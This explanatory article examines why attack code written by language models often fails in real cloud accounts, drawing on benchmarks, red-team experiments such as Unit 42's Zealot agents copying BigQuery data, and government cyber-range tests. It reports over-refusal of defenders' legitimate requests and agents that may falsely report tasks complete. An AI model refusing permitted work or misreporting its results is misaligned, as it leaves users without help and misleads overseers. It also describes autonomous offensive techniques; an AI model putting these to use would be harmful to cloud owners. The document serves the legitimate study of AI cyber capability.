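# Why attack code written by language models often fails in real cloud environments

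## What it takes for attack code to work in a cloud

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code, and some people ask them for code that attacks other computers. Security researchers call this an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a flaw in a system to do something the system's owner does not allow. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models produce exploits, mostly on practice targets built for the purpose. But many of the systems a real attacker would want to reach are in cloud environments. These are computers, storage and services that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and controls through accounts, permissions and programmed requests.

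A model can pass a security test and then write code that breaks, or does nothing, in a real cloud account. *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), a post by the security company Netskope, reports that scripts written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed 18 of 20 trials on an ordinary physical computer but 3 of 20 on a desktop rented from Amazon's cloud. Whether such a gap protects anyone depends on its causes, many of which are mundane.

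### Writing code without seeing the target

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large body of writing, including published programs, manuals and answers on programming forums. When someone requests a script, the model uses the patterns it learned to produce the text most likely to follow the request. This works very well for things that are the same for every customer, such as the grammar of a programming language or the usual way of opening a file.

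Facts about a particular cloud environment are harder for a model to supply. For example, a harmless script that copies last night's backup out of a company's cloud storage needs the name of the storage area, its region and an identity with permission to read it. The model's training text is unlikely to contain any of these. In single-shot generation, the model writes the code once, without running it or seeing the result, so it has to guess whatever the user has not supplied or use a placeholder. Technical manuals are full of placeholders, such as the 123456789012 that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, prints where a customer's account number would go. A script can look things up when it runs, but a model that never sees the replies has to anticipate them all when it writes the code.

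An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reads the results and tries again. Given the backup job, an agent can request a list of storage areas and find the right name, and if a step fails, it can use the error message to try to correct it. This advantage is limited because look-ups are also requests, which the account may refuse.

Training text also goes out of date. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a review of 19 papers on attacks driven by language models, Happe and Cito (2025) write that defenders close the most publicised weaknesses and attackers move on to others, so a model trained on older text may learn methods that have gone out of fashion. They also observe that newer models learn newer tools from newer training text, so any particular gap may not last. Neither point is based on an experiment.

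### What differs from one cloud account to the next

AWS is a convenient example because it publishes detailed rules for its cloud. Other providers have their own versions of most of what follows.

Permissions matter most in determining whether attack code works in a cloud. Starting a machine, reading a file and creating a user are all requests, and written policies determine whether each one succeeds. According to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, a request fails unless a policy allows it, and a policy that explicitly denies it overrides any that allow it. A script with no mistakes can therefore succeed in one account and fail in another. Environment dependence is the degree to which code works only under the particular software, settings and permissions it was written for, and permissions are a large part of it in a cloud.

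Names also vary between accounts. Each AWS account has a unique 12-digit number, which is part of the full name of many things inside the account. AWS does not treat this number as a secret. By default, two customers in the same part of AWS cannot use the same name for a storage area, or "bucket", at the same time. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* tells developers not to assume that the name they want is free, and warns that a request with a wrong name could act on the wrong bucket. Code that guesses a name incorrectly may therefore reach another customer's storage instead of producing an error.

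Providers also change their systems, sometimes in these same details. On 12 March 2026, AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced a second naming scheme, which lets customers reserve names that only their own account can create. A model whose training text ended before that date would know only the older scheme. In the same month, AWS (2026) listed services that it would close only to new customers from 30 April, including App Runner, which hosts web applications. A request to use App Runner may now work for an existing customer and fail for a new one. AWS closes other services to everyone, typically ending support twelve months after announcing the closure. Its *Services in Sunset* includes closures announced as recently as 29 September 2026.

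Even a correct request with the right permissions can fail, because capacity is limited. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists common reasons why a rented machine does not start. The account may have reached its limit for the region, AWS may have no spare machines of that type, or the region may not offer the type at all. Spare capacity can return within minutes, so code that fails once may work shortly afterwards. If the account's owner enforces a newer security setting, any request to start a machine without it is also rejected.

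Finally, providers commonly log requests. AWS keeps a log for every account by default, and AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes it as an unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events, such as the creation or deletion of a machine or a user. An agent that works by trial and error can leave traces there, but these help stop an attack only if a person or a monitoring program acts on them.

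### Four outcomes that all get called success

Suppose a company runs a web application on a rented machine and keeps its customer records in cloud storage, and someone attacks it with code written by a language model. At minimum, *the code runs*, meaning that it starts, finishes and reports no error, but this doesn't show that it affected the target. The code may also *trigger a flaw*, for instance by crashing the application. It may *yield unauthorised access*, meaning that it obtains something the owner never granted, such as the application's own rights in the account. Finally, the attack may *reach its goal*, in this case a copy of the records. Unauthorised access may not be enough to reach that goal, because the permission rules may not let the application read the records.

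A proof of concept belongs to the second outcome. It is code meant to show that someone can trigger a flaw, usually under favourable conditions, and people who work with exploits distinguish it from a finished tool. VulDB, a database of software flaws, ranks it below a "functional" exploit, which works in most situations, and a professional one, which has solid error handling and very high reliability. The favourable conditions are often visible in the code itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a class of AI malware samples, many of which target the machine they run on or private network addresses, as a researcher's demonstration would. An operational attack targets a system in real use, which the attacker does not control and whose owner may respond.

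*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get between triggering a flaw and gaining control. It gave them 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page programs in Google's Chrome browser, and graded sixteen separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running code of the attacker's choice. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on public release, did so on 18 of the 41. A test that only checked for crashes would have missed most of that difference.

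Those models had an easier task because Lee and Brumley told them which flaw to use and showed them the repair. An attacker who starts from nothing must both find a flaw and exploit it, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) stresses that these are different skills. The attacker also has more to do after the exploit works. Happe and Cito list seven phases in the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard description of an attack that comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Exploitation is the fourth phase, and the attacker acts on the objective only in the seventh.

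### How a benchmark task is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic rule for deciding success. In an invented example that involves no attack, the target is a practice cloud account with twenty files, only one of which the agent has permission to read. The goal is to find that file and report the word inside it. The agent's tools are a command that lists files and a command that opens one. Its budget is thirty turns, each made up of one round of thinking by the model and one use of a tool. The scoring rule is a small program that records a pass if the reported word matches the one the designers planted, and a fail otherwise. A run is one complete attempt at the task.

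Small choices in this design change what a pass means. If the instructions name the file, the agent doesn't have to search for it. If the planted word is easy to guess, an agent may pass without opening any files. The turn budget matters just as much. An agent that opens the files one by one always finds the right one with thirty turns, but less than half the time with ten.

Real benchmarks have the same parts on a larger scale. Each task in ExploitBench contains one flaw, along with the program's source code, a short description and the repair. The agent has six tools and 300 turns. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of money or time because prices and speeds differ between companies for reasons unrelated to skill. To prevent an agent from passing merely by claiming success, their grader runs each submission against untouched copies of the program. For many of the sixteen abilities, it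 also checks the submission with fresh random values.

Among the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, those that stated a limit allowed between 15 and 60 steps, or between ten minutes and 48 hours. All of them reported success or failure for each task, but only six of the 18 systems came with any record of partial progress. Epoch AI describes two benchmarks that define success differently. In CyberGym, a model scores by making a program crash, while in ExploitGym it has to run its own code and retrieve a secret, though with the standard protections switched off.

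Two kinds of test are common in this field. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent breaks into a practice target to find a hidden string, the flag, which proves that the break-in worked. Each task usually tests one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

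Benchmark designers try to keep their benchmarks unchanged so that old and new scores can be compared. Lee and Brumley pinned every software package they could identify to a fixed date, because an exploit that works now may fail when a component changes. Cloud customers and attackers cannot pin the provider's software in this way.

### Three views of the gap

Some researchers think the unreliability of generated code is a real barrier to attacks, because code that breaks in an unfamiliar account may do little harm there, and a person who needed a model to write it may be unable to fix it. In 2025, Netskope concluded, mainly from its tests of GPT-4 and an older model, that unreliability held back malware built on language models.

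Others hold that newer agents have mostly closed the gap, because they can look up what earlier models guessed and fix what fails. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs by AISI's count. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

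The remaining position is that benchmark scores cannot show which of these is true, because the tests leave out much of what an attacker would face in a defended system. AISI says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

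## The view that generated attack code is too unreliable to use

Some malware now carries requests to a language model instead of finished instructions. It sends the requests from the victim's machine and runs whatever code comes back, with nobody there to correct mistakes. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* describes one example, Promptsteal, which gets short Windows commands from the language model Qwen2.5-Coder and uses them to collect documents. Google's researchers considered such techniques experimental and unable, so far, to compromise a victim's network.

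Unreliable code is a serious problem for malware of this kind, and it also matters when a person runs the attack. A skilled attacker can repair a faulty script but could often have written it without help, while a beginner may be unable to fix it. If so, models give the least help to beginners, the group that would add most to the number of capable attackers. Anna Pham, an analyst at the security company Huntress, sees a similar pattern in incidents. She says in IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) that models write simple scripts effectively, but that complex malware still "requires a lot of tuning from the threat-actor side".

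### The Netskope test

Netskope investigated whether malware could rely on a model for nearly all of its code. Its researchers first asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for a script that would hide inside a Windows program and shut down security software. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older model, wrote one immediately, while GPT-4 refused at first and complied later. Netskope published no scores for how well those scripts worked.

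Netskope tested reliability on a narrower task. Each script had to determine whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a physical one. Malware authors care about this because security analysts often study suspicious programs inside virtual machines. The researchers ran the scripts on a virtual machine made with VMware Workstation, a desktop rented from Amazon's cloud (also a virtual machine), and a physical computer. A script passed if it finished without crashing and gave the right answer, which was "yes" on the first two and "no" on the third.

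The table shows the passes, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of the true pass rate from a small sample. The last column shows the score of a script that answers "no" without checking anything, a comparison that Netskope did not run.

| Where the script ran | Right answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | Yes | 10 of 20 (30% to 70%) | 12 of 20 (39% to 78%) | 0 of 20 |
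| Amazon cloud desktop | Yes | 3 of 20 (5% to 36%) | 2 of 20 (3% to 30%) | 0 of 20 |
| Physical computer | No | 18 of 20 (70% to 97%) | 18 of 20 (70% to 97%) | 20 of 20 |

The two ends of each interval are (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 passes in 20, this gives 20.6% plus or minus 15.4 percentage points. The formula assumes the trials are independent. Netskope doesn't state whether it ran the same twenty scripts in all three places or wrote new ones for each.

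### What the scores mean

GPT-4's good score on the physical computer is weak evidence that its code works, because a script that always answers "no" would score even higher there. That script would fail every trial on the cloud desktop, where GPT-4's scripts failed 17 of 20.

A fairer measure is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Statisticians call this Youden's index, and it averages zero for any script that ignores its surroundings, including one that guesses at random. GPT-4's scripts detected the cloud desktop in 15% of trials and failed on the physical computer in 10%. If all the failures on the physical computer were false alarms, GPT-4's index for the cloud desktop is only 5 points, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's is zero. If they were all crashes, GPT-4's index is 15 points, which is still poor.

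On VMware, the same calculation gives at least 40 points for GPT-4 and 50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so many of those scripts did recognise a virtual machine. The most informative comparison is between VMware and the cloud desktop, since the right answer is "yes" in both. GPT-4 fell from 10 passes to 3, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 12 to 2. If the environment made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4's would appear by chance about one time in 25, by Fisher's exact test, and one as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's less than one time in 400. Netskope attributes the drop to features of modern cloud desktops that the code ignored. This is reasonable evidence that the code's success depends on the environment, though only for one task and two old models.

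Netskope also tried GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In preliminary tests, its scripts passed 18 of 20 trials on the cloud desktop (an interval of 70% to 97%). That doesn't overlap with GPT-4's interval, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Netskope published no score for GPT-5 on the physical computer, and a script that always answers "yes" would pass all 20 trials on the cloud desktop. The index for GPT-5's scripts would be 80 points if they also passed 18 of 20 trials on the physical computer, but zero if they passed only 2. Real progress is the likelier explanation, and Netskope wrote that the reliability problem "appears to be closing rapidly", but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

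The scores also don't separate scripts that crash from scripts that finish with the wrong answer, although a crash is a coding mistake and a wrong answer shows that the model didn't know what to look for. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reported that the generated code did not "run consistently", but Netskope gave no figures for crashes alone.

The test is also limited as evidence about cloud attacks because recognising a virtual machine doesn't exploit a flaw, yield unauthorised access or depend on the account's permissions. A model's result therefore doesn't establish whether it can write a working exploit or code that a real cloud account would accept. Netskope sells security products, and no independent group has published a repeat of its test.

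### Why one small error is enough

Exploits have much less room for error than most programs because they often have to place exact values at exact positions in memory. A sales report with a column in the wrong place is still useful, but a slightly wrong value in an exploit usually crashes the target program or has no effect. In terms of the four outcomes described earlier, a nearly correct exploit may trigger the flaw without yielding any access.

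*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) tested language models on five exercises that students use to learn about exploits, rewritten so that a solution memorised from the training text would no longer work. No model produced a working exploit for any of the five, although GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually made only one or two errors per attempt.

Many of the errors were a wrong number or a missing step. In one exercise, every attempt miscalculated the amount of filler needed before the important part of the input, and half used a wrong memory address or left one out. In another, 60% of attempts made the filler too short and 30% put two parts in the wrong order. Other failures came from good programming habits. One exercise depended on two operations interfering with each other, and some attempts failed because they included the standard safeguard against such interference.

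This result could support the view that generated code is unreliable, because an exploit with one or two errors still fails. But such an attempt is also close to working, and a person or an agent that can see what went wrong may need to make only a few corrections.

Small errors can make generated attack code fail most of the time, but a modest improvement in accuracy can make it work most of the time. Suppose an exploit needs twenty details to be right and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole exploit then works about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the model improves to 99% per detail, the exploit works about 82% of the time. Failure rates for older models are therefore a poor guide to how often newer ones will fail.

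In a larger test, *PentestEval* (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for exploits against practice websites hosted on Amazon Lightsail, a service that rents out simple virtual machines. Experts prepared descriptions of the weaknesses for the models to use. On average, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% had the intended effect. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, reached 44%. Claude 3.7 reached only 11%, although 61% of its exploits ran. The paper recorded the few explicit refusals separately, so they do not explain the low scores.

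The researchers hosted these targets in a cloud, but the weaknesses were in the websites, so the code did not have to deal with the cloud account's permission rules. Those rules cause many of the failures described in the previous section, so the same models would probably score lower against the account itself, though nobody has tested this directly.

*PentestEval* also compares generated code with ready-made exploits. Its researchers automatically searched Metasploit, a public collection of such exploits, and ran a match where they found one. This worked in only 5.6% of cases, mostly because the collection rarely had a suitable exploit. An attacker who would otherwise depend on Metasploit would gain from a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, but that success rate could be useless for malware that has to work on its first attempt.

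### Forescout's two tests

The broadest evidence for this view comes from the security company Forescout, which set out to test more than 50 models between February and April 2025. These included 23 "underground" models, which criminals advertise as free of restrictions. Twelve of those were abandoned, or their sellers would not provide normal access, so Forescout's tables cover 44 models.

Each model faced up to four exercises. In the first two, it had to find a known flaw in about 350 lines of code. In the last two, it had to help a researcher build a working exploit for a small practice program. Models had up to five attempts at the first exploit exercise, and those that failed generally did not go on to the second.

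Forescout reported that 48% and 55% of models failed the two exercises on finding flaws, while 66% and 93% failed the two on exploits. The 93% figure is 41 of all 44 models, so it includes models that never attempted the last exercise because they had failed the one before. Of the 15 models in the tables that passed the first exploit exercise, three passed the second.

Those three models also had a lot of help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in its first run after more than two hours of dialogue and succeeded in its third, after the researcher made small corrections. DeepSeek V3 needed four runs. OpenAI's o3-mini-high needed two, and the researcher fixed errors in its quotation marks and its choice of Python version. A person without programming experience might have given up at any of these points.

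Some other failures had little to do with a model's knowledge of security. One underground service displayed its answers on a web page that treated certain characters as formatting, which corrupted the code. Several others ran as chatbots on Telegram, a messaging app that limits messages to 4,096 characters, and some treated every message as a new conversation. Four open-source models gave correct fragments in different runs, but only someone who already understood the exploit could have combined them. Forescout also warned that the models sounded confident when they were wrong, which is most likely to mislead the beginners who depend on them.

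Michele Campobasso, who led Forescout's research, concluded that "vibe hacking", or letting an AI system do the hacking, "is not a current threat", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can’t Hack It—Yet* (2025). But Forescout noted that exercises that were difficult for models in February had become more feasible by April, and it expected agents to reduce the need for human help.

Forescout repeated the exercises in 2026 with eight newer models, this time as agents. All eight found both flaws. Four produced a working exploit in the first exploit exercise without a person steering them. Two of those four, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also solved the second. Three of the four models that failed the first exploit exercise had identified the flaw, but their code only crashed the program.

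The percentages from the two years are not directly comparable because Forescout tested a wide range of models in 2025, including some very small ones, but in 2026 chose eight that it expected to do well. The share that failed the second exploit exercise fell from 93% to 75%, partly because of this choice. More importantly, two models did alone what three had previously done only with a person's help.

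Small errors still caused some failures in the repeat. Gemini 3 Pro failed the second exploit exercise, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed with help. In some runs, it made a minor mistake in a command and then worked on fixing it instead of continuing with its original plan. Forescout suggests that a researcher's corrections had prevented this in 2025. Working in a loop can therefore remove some kinds of failure but introduce another.

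Forescout then tried the eight models on real software. It gave them an old version of OpenNDS, a program behind the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks, and asked for a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Forescout's own researchers had already found such flaws in that version. Each model had five runs. The models found a real flaw of the right kind in five of the 40 runs. In 28, they reported a flaw that did not exist or that nobody could exploit, and in seven they concluded that there was nothing to find.

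Claude Opus 4.6 had three of the five successes, and in one it found a flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed. Kimi K2.5 had solved both exploit exercises but gave false reports in all five of its runs, so success on small practice programs was a poor guide to performance on a larger one. False reports are a bigger problem for a beginner, who may spend hours on each, than for someone who can check them quickly. In a later search of the same software, Forescout used a separate agent to check the reports, and the agent rejected four of six.

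### Refusals and softened code

AI companies train their models to decline requests that could cause harm, so a model that can write an exploit may refuse to. These refusals make the model less reliable for an attacker, although they result from the company's decision and not from a lack of skill.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals affect people with legitimate reasons to ask, using 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, which Meta offers for anyone to download. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware but none about reading system logs.

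Even a low rate of refusal matters in a long job. If a model refused 12.2% of requests at random, a ten-request job would finish without a refusal only 27% of the time. In practice, refusals cluster on particular topics, so some jobs would go smoothly and others would stop early. A person can notice a refusal and change the plan, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report its task as complete.

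The refusals they counted included partial answers, such as "degraded assistance", in which a model gives general guidance but leaves out the details needed to act on it. They found refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, so their count could miss code that a model had weakened without any notice in the answer.

OpenAI deliberately trains its models to give partial answers to some requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. This works badly in cybersecurity, where the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a training method that judges whether the answer is safe, not just what the person asking seems to intend. When a full answer would be risky, the model should give general guidance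 that nobody can directly use to cause harm.

In training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, h, and a score for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer that clearly breaks the rules has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. A safe answer gets a higher reward if it is also helpful, so the model learns to look for a harmless way to help. A refusal that includes an explanation and constructive alternatives can also get a good reward.

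This training is a plausible explanation for a result Netskope got from GPT-5, though neither company has confirmed the connection. Netskope asked for the script that hides inside another program. Instead of refusing, the model wrote what it called a "safer" version, which did the opposite of what the researchers had requested. Netskope concluded that this made GPT-5 unreliable for an attack with several steps. Such code could run without an error and do nothing for the attacker, who would discover the problem only by checking its effect. But the training method does not require a model to hide the change, since the sample answer that Yuan and colleagues print is open about what it leaves out.

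Refusals can make a newer model less useful to an attacker than an older one. When Forescout repeated its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit exercises, which o3-mini-high had completed with help a year earlier. Forescout attributes the refusals to a change in OpenAI's policy, so its results don't show whether the model could have written the exploits.

A model's refusal rate can be a poor measure of its skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model and offers only to approved security professionals, responded to 95%. OpenAI did not report how many of the answers worked.

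Campbell and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot get an approved account can choose a different model. This used to mean accepting much weaker code, since none of the 16 open-source models in Forescout's 2025 test produced a working exploit. A year later, Kimi K2.5, also open-source, solved both exploit exercises without refusing.

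## The view that newer agents have mostly overcome the unreliability

Most of the failures in the previous section came from models that wrote code without running it, or that relied on a person to run it and report back. People who think newer agents have overcome the problem can accept those results but attribute them to weaker models that lacked the feedback an agent gets. Netskope's retest with GPT-5 also suggested that newer models make fewer mistakes on the first attempt. The evidence for this view is strong for simulated company networks but much more limited for cloud accounts.

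### How feedback repairs code

Suppose the backup script from the first section stops because a code library it needs isn't installed. The agent finds the library's name in the error message and installs it. The second run fails because of a wrong storage name, which the agent looks up and corrects, and the third run copies the file.

Feedback helps more when each message reveals more. The imagined exploit in the previous section has twenty details, each right 95% of the time, so it works on the first try about 36% of the time. On average, one detail is wrong (20 × 0.05 = 1), and in 92% of cases no more than two are. An agent that can find and fix two errors would succeed 92% of the time with the same model.

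That only works if the feedback shows where the errors are. If the reply is just "failed", a single error could be in any of 20 places, and two errors could be in any of 190 pairs of places (20 × 19 / 2). The calculation also assumes the model can fix any error it finds. A model that was wrong about the target the first time may get the correction wrong for the same reason.

| What goes wrong | What the agent sees | Can feedback repair it? |
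|---|---|---|
| A library is missing | An error that names the library | Usually |
| A name is wrong | An error about that name | Usually, if the agent can look up the real one |
| The identity lacks permission | A refusal | No, unless the owner left another route open |
| The flaw isn't there | The same failure that a faulty exploit gives | No |
| The code runs but has no effect | Nothing unusual | Not unless the agent checks the result |

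When a request is refused for lack of permission, the reason is clear, but rewriting the request won't help because only someone with authority over the account can change the rule. The agent can look for other actions its identity is allowed to take, but whether any exist depends on how carefully the owner wrote the rules.

A missing flaw is harder to recognise. An exploit will fail every time if the owner has already repaired the flaw, but a badly written exploit will also fail every time when the flaw is still there. An agent that can't distinguish these cases may keep rewriting code that could never work. When code finishes normally but does nothing, the agent may not even detect that something needs correcting. For instance, an empty search result could mean that there are no records or that the script looked in the wrong place.

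Working in a loop also gives an agent more chances to create its own errors. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or resolve errors they caused themselves.

Even so, there is a good argument that clouds suit agents. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 points out that anything a customer can do in a cloud can also be done through an API, and that clouds have services for finding out what resources an account contains and who may use them.

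### The Zealot experiment

Unit 42 tested this argument on Google's cloud. In April 2026, it described running a system of agents called Zealot in an isolated project there, where it had planted weaknesses. The researchers gave Zealot one broad instruction of a few sentences, saying that it was on a rented machine and that its mission was to take sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large tables of data. They didn't explain how to do this, but Zealot reached the data and copied it out.

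Zealot consisted of a supervisor and three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud accounts. The supervisor decided what to do next and gave each specialist only the instructions for its current job. The specialists reported their findings to a shared record, which only the supervisor could see in full. Unit 42 chose this design because less centralised designs had led to redundant or conflicting actions. It also found a shared record more reliable than a growing history of messages, which could overwhelm the agents with irrelevant material.

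Feedback mattered to the result. When the first identity Zealot obtained turned out to have few permissions, the supervisor sent a specialist back to search further, which led to an identity with more. Zealot later granted itself a permission it lacked, but only because the account's rules were too loose. Unit 42 notes that removing any one of the linked weaknesses would have stalled the operation.

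The system wasn't fully autonomous, however. Agents got stuck in loops several times, and people had to intervene. The network specialist would often examine one address exhaustively, although a person watching could see immediately that it was irrelevant. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* also reports these interventions, though they make the "autonomously" in its title too strong.

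Unit 42 doesn't name the models it used, so readers can't tell whether the attack required the best ones available or whether cheaper ones could have done it. It also doesn't give a success rate over repeated runs. The attack it describes could have come from a system that succeeds once in twenty runs or one that succeeds nineteen times in twenty. Zealot is therefore good evidence that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often one would work.

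It is also unclear how typical the target was. Unit 42 says that most cloud environments contain the kinds of weaknesses it planted, but it cites no survey, and its parent company sells products for finding them. The company also lists eight kinds of alert that its products raise in response to Zealot's behaviour. A customer with suitable monitoring would therefore be able to see an attack like this one, though the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would respond in time.

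### RAND's chatbots and agents

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has given the same attack exercises first to people with chatbots and then to agents. The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Its 157 participants attempted challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

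The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack. Differences in whole-chain completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. The largest apparent benefit was on the easiest chain, where AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work throughout.

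These results don't rule out that AI helped. With 157 people split in half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 16 percentage points on a task that half of them complete, and an even larger gap within each skill group. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains with or without AI, so any benefit could hardly show up there. Refusals also hindered the AI group. Half of its participants had a model decline a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

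In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had up to eight hours and usually failed the harder ones. The total cost was less than US$20. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and intervened only to get past programs that had stopped responding.

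This counters one of the best arguments for the opposing view, that beginners gain little from a model because they can't repair its code. With an agent, they may not need to repair it. But Sperisen and colleagues didn't test Claude Code with a new group of novices. They infer from the simplicity of the instructions that novices could succeed, and they assume that a novice can install the program. A real beginner would also have to recognise when a program had stopped responding.

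The comparison is also weaker because not every solution came from a fresh start. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack.

The two studies differ in both the model and how it was used, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from working in a loop. A ranking by the American consultancy Booz Allen gives some idea of how much the surrounding software can matter. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models with a score of 13, 67 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen paired it with a harness, software that connects a model to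 hacking tools and keeps it on task.

This doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because a harness also provides better tools. It does show that a model's low score can be a poor guide to how an agent built on it will perform. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of the 18 models could carry out a complete attack, but that finding applies to the models without the extra harness. Booz Allen devised the index and sells security services.

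### The British government's ranges

AISI has the best repeated measurements, because it runs each model several times on the same simulated network. The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, has about 20 machines. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* added results for Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it.

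| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
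| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The first completion of Cooling Tower, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported at the same time, is stronger evidence. The earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office systems, so its attempts showed little about its ability to attack industrial ones.

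Counting the steps an agent completes shows partial progress that counting only complete successes misses. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A larger budget lets an agent work for longer, and AISI found that each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off.

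With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about six more than with 10 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the larger budget, six more than Opus 4.6. On this range, giving a model ten times as many tokens added about as many steps as switching to a much stronger model. This supports the claim that tests with little or no feedback understate what a model can do. GPT-5.5 provides a smaller example. It solved five of AISI's six longest single-skill tasks on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

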